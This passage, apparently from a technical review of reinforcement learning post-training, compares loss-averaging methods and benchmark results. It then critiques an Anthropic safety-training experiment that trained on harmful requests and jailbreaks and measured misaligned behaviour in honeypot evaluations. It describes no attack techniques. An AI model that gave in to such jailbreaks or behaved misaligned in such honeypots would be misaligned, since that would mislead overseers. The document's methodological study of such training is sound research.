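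Two arms with the same total number of updates should also make the same number of updates per round of collected answers. Software often collects a large round of answers and makes several updates from it, so the later updates use answers from an outdated version of the model. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents that act over many turns. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the success rate fell from 60.8% to 52.7% when they sampled four times as many groups in each round and kept the update batch the same size.

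### Three ways to average over sampled answers

Reinforcement learning software has to combine the losses on individual tokens, as SFT software does. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by the first author of *Tülu 3*, describes three common averages. GRPO in its standard form uses the per-sequence average and DAPO the per-token average, both familiar from SFT. Dr. GRPO, another variant, divides every answer's summed loss by the same constant, usually the maximum answer length L_max. For B answers, this gives

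$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_{\max}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

A token then has the same weight in every batch, as with the constant divisor in Song and colleagues' speech experiment.

Suppose one prompt has four answers, one right and one wrong at each of two lengths, 100 and 1,000 tokens. The advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. With a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, the weights are as follows.

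| Average | Each token of a short answer | Each token of a long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sequence (GRPO) | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Per-token (DAPO) | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Fixed-length (Dr. GRPO) | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Per-sequence averaging gives a short wrong answer and one ten times as long the same total penalty, so each token in the long answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token in the short one.

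This can change the length of the model's answers. At the point where the short answers end and the long ones continue, per-sequence averaging gives ending ten times the weight of continuing. If the reasoning has already gone wrong and the answer will be wrong either way, ending is discouraged more than continuing, and the model learns to keep writing. If the reasoning is sound and the answer will be right either way, ending is encouraged more, and the model learns to be brief. If nothing in the text so far indicates whether the answer will be right, the two effects cancel on average. The other two averages give ending and continuing equal weight, so neither effect arises.

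Per-sequence averaging favours shorter answers in SFT, but in reinforcement learning its effect depends on how often the model is right. Two sets of prompts that differ in difficulty can therefore push answer lengths in opposite directions, even with identical software.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, mistakenly attributes the thinly spread penalty on long wrong answers to per-token averaging. Per-token averaging does give long answers more total weight, but the table shows that per-sequence averaging spreads the penalty thinly. Method names don't reliably identify the type of averaging either. The run labelled GRPO in *ARLArena* averages per token, unlike standard GRPO. DAPO also differs from GRPO in its sampling and in its limits on how far an update can go, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. As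 with SFT, a paper therefore has to state its formula and how the software splits batches.

### Tests on maths problems and agents

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a base model and an "aligned" version that had already had further training, and changed only whether they averaged per token or per sequence. They trained on maths problems of different difficulty and tested on six maths benchmarks. For the base model, per-token averaging learned faster and reached higher accuracy, especially on hard problems. For the aligned model, per-sequence averaging did better on most of the datasets. They suggest that the aligned model already reasons reliably, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary and may even harm it.

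The finding for the base model is more convincing than the one for aligned models, because reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of aligned models by only about 2% in this study, which leaves little room for one average to beat another. The paper presents the comparison as smoothed learning curves and does not report how much the results vary between random seeds. Safety training usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, so the aligned-model result is more relevant to it, but that result comes from maths problems, which have a single correct answer, unlike refusals.

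Wang and colleagues compared the same two averages on agents. Besides ALFWorld, they used WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and AIME competition problems with access to Python. The table shows success rates, counting an AIME problem as a success if at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Task | Model size | Per-token | Per-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 4 billion | 62.4% | 72.6% |
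| ALFWorld | 8 billion | 50.9% | 49.3% |
| WebShop | 4 billion | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| WebShop | 8 billion | 74.0% | 83.6% |
| Sokoban | 4 billion | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| AIME | 4 billion | 50.0% | 27.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 4 billion | 30.8% | 21.6% |

On both tasks that Wang and colleagues tested at two model sizes, the averaging method that worked better for the smaller model worked worse for the larger one. From their table, the effect of averaging seems often large but hard to predict in direction, although they describe it as limited and the overall trends as consistent across sizes. Random variation may explain part of this, since agent training is unstable and the table gives no spread between seeds. With per-token averaging, the larger model even did worse on ALFWorld than the smaller one.

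The maths results are easier to explain. Wang and colleagues note that maths answers vary more in length than answers to the other tasks, so the choice of average has more effect on how much each answer counts. The maths runs also started from a base model, for which Liu and colleagues found per-token averaging better. Neither explanation applies to Sokoban, where turns were limited to 512 tokens and the model had already been through SFT, yet per-token averaging still scored 15 points higher.

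A "sequence" in these agent tests is one turn, because the software splits each attempt at a task into turns before training. Per-sequence averaging therefore gives each turn equal weight, rather than each attempt. An attempt that fails after 50 turns has five times the weight of one that succeeds after 10, so long failures are not under-penalised as a whole. Splitting can also affect the number of updates. Each round on ALFWorld had 128 attempts of up to 50 turns, with mini-batches of 256. If the software fills the mini-batches with turns, a round of 10-turn attempts gives 5 updates and a round of 50-turn attempts gives 25. A comparison of two sets of agent tasks would then have to count updates directly, because the same number of rounds could produce different numbers of updates.

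### Anthropic's safety environments with added tools

Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4, made from its base model with supervised training. The simplest training environments (prompts together with their scoring) had a short system prompt or none, and mostly contained a harmful request or a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model out of its safeguards). The researchers then made augmented versions with the same user messages, longer and more varied system prompts, and definitions of tools that the model never needed. The model's behaviour in the honeypots improved faster per training step when the training mixture included augmented environments.

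Keeping the user messages fixed was a good choice because it rules out the explanation that one mixture covered more kinds of harmful request. But the arms still differed in several ways when trained for the same number of steps.

The most obvious difference is in processed tokens, because the new system prompts and tool definitions make every prompt longer. The added text carries no loss, so it probably doesn't explain the better behaviour by itself. The number of generated tokens may also have changed, for instance if the model discussed the system prompt before it refused. With per-token averaging, longer answers would give the augmented environments more weight in the mixture. The researchers report neither token counts nor the averaging method for this experiment.

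Difficulty is a more serious concern. Some of the new system prompts described a scenario in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable, so the model probably made more mistakes on them. If its success rate was 99% in a simple environment and 90% in the augmented version, a group of eight answers would include both successes and failures 8% of the time in the simple environment and 57% of the time in the augmented one. The augmented environment would then provide about seven times as many useful groups per step. Anthropic's method may not use groups, but under any method that compares rewards with an expected value, the model learns little from requests it nearly always handles correctly. The faster improvement per step could therefore come entirely from harder prompts, not from the tools.

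Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity. It may instead have occurred because the augmented environments looked more like the honeypots, where the model also has tools and a detailed system prompt. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the tool definitions and system prompts changed together. The size of the effect is also unclear. *Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial in its introduction, but describes the improvement as "small but significant" in its results section.

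The researchers could learn more from their existing runs by plotting the same scores against generated tokens and against the number of answers with a non-zero advantage. If the curves then coincided, the augmented environments would mainly have supplied more training signal per step. Two more arms, one with only the tool definitions and one with only the new system prompts, would show which change mattered. If the tool definitions alone produced most of the improvement, difficulty would be an unlikely explanation, since a list of unused tools gives the model no reason to help with a harmful request.
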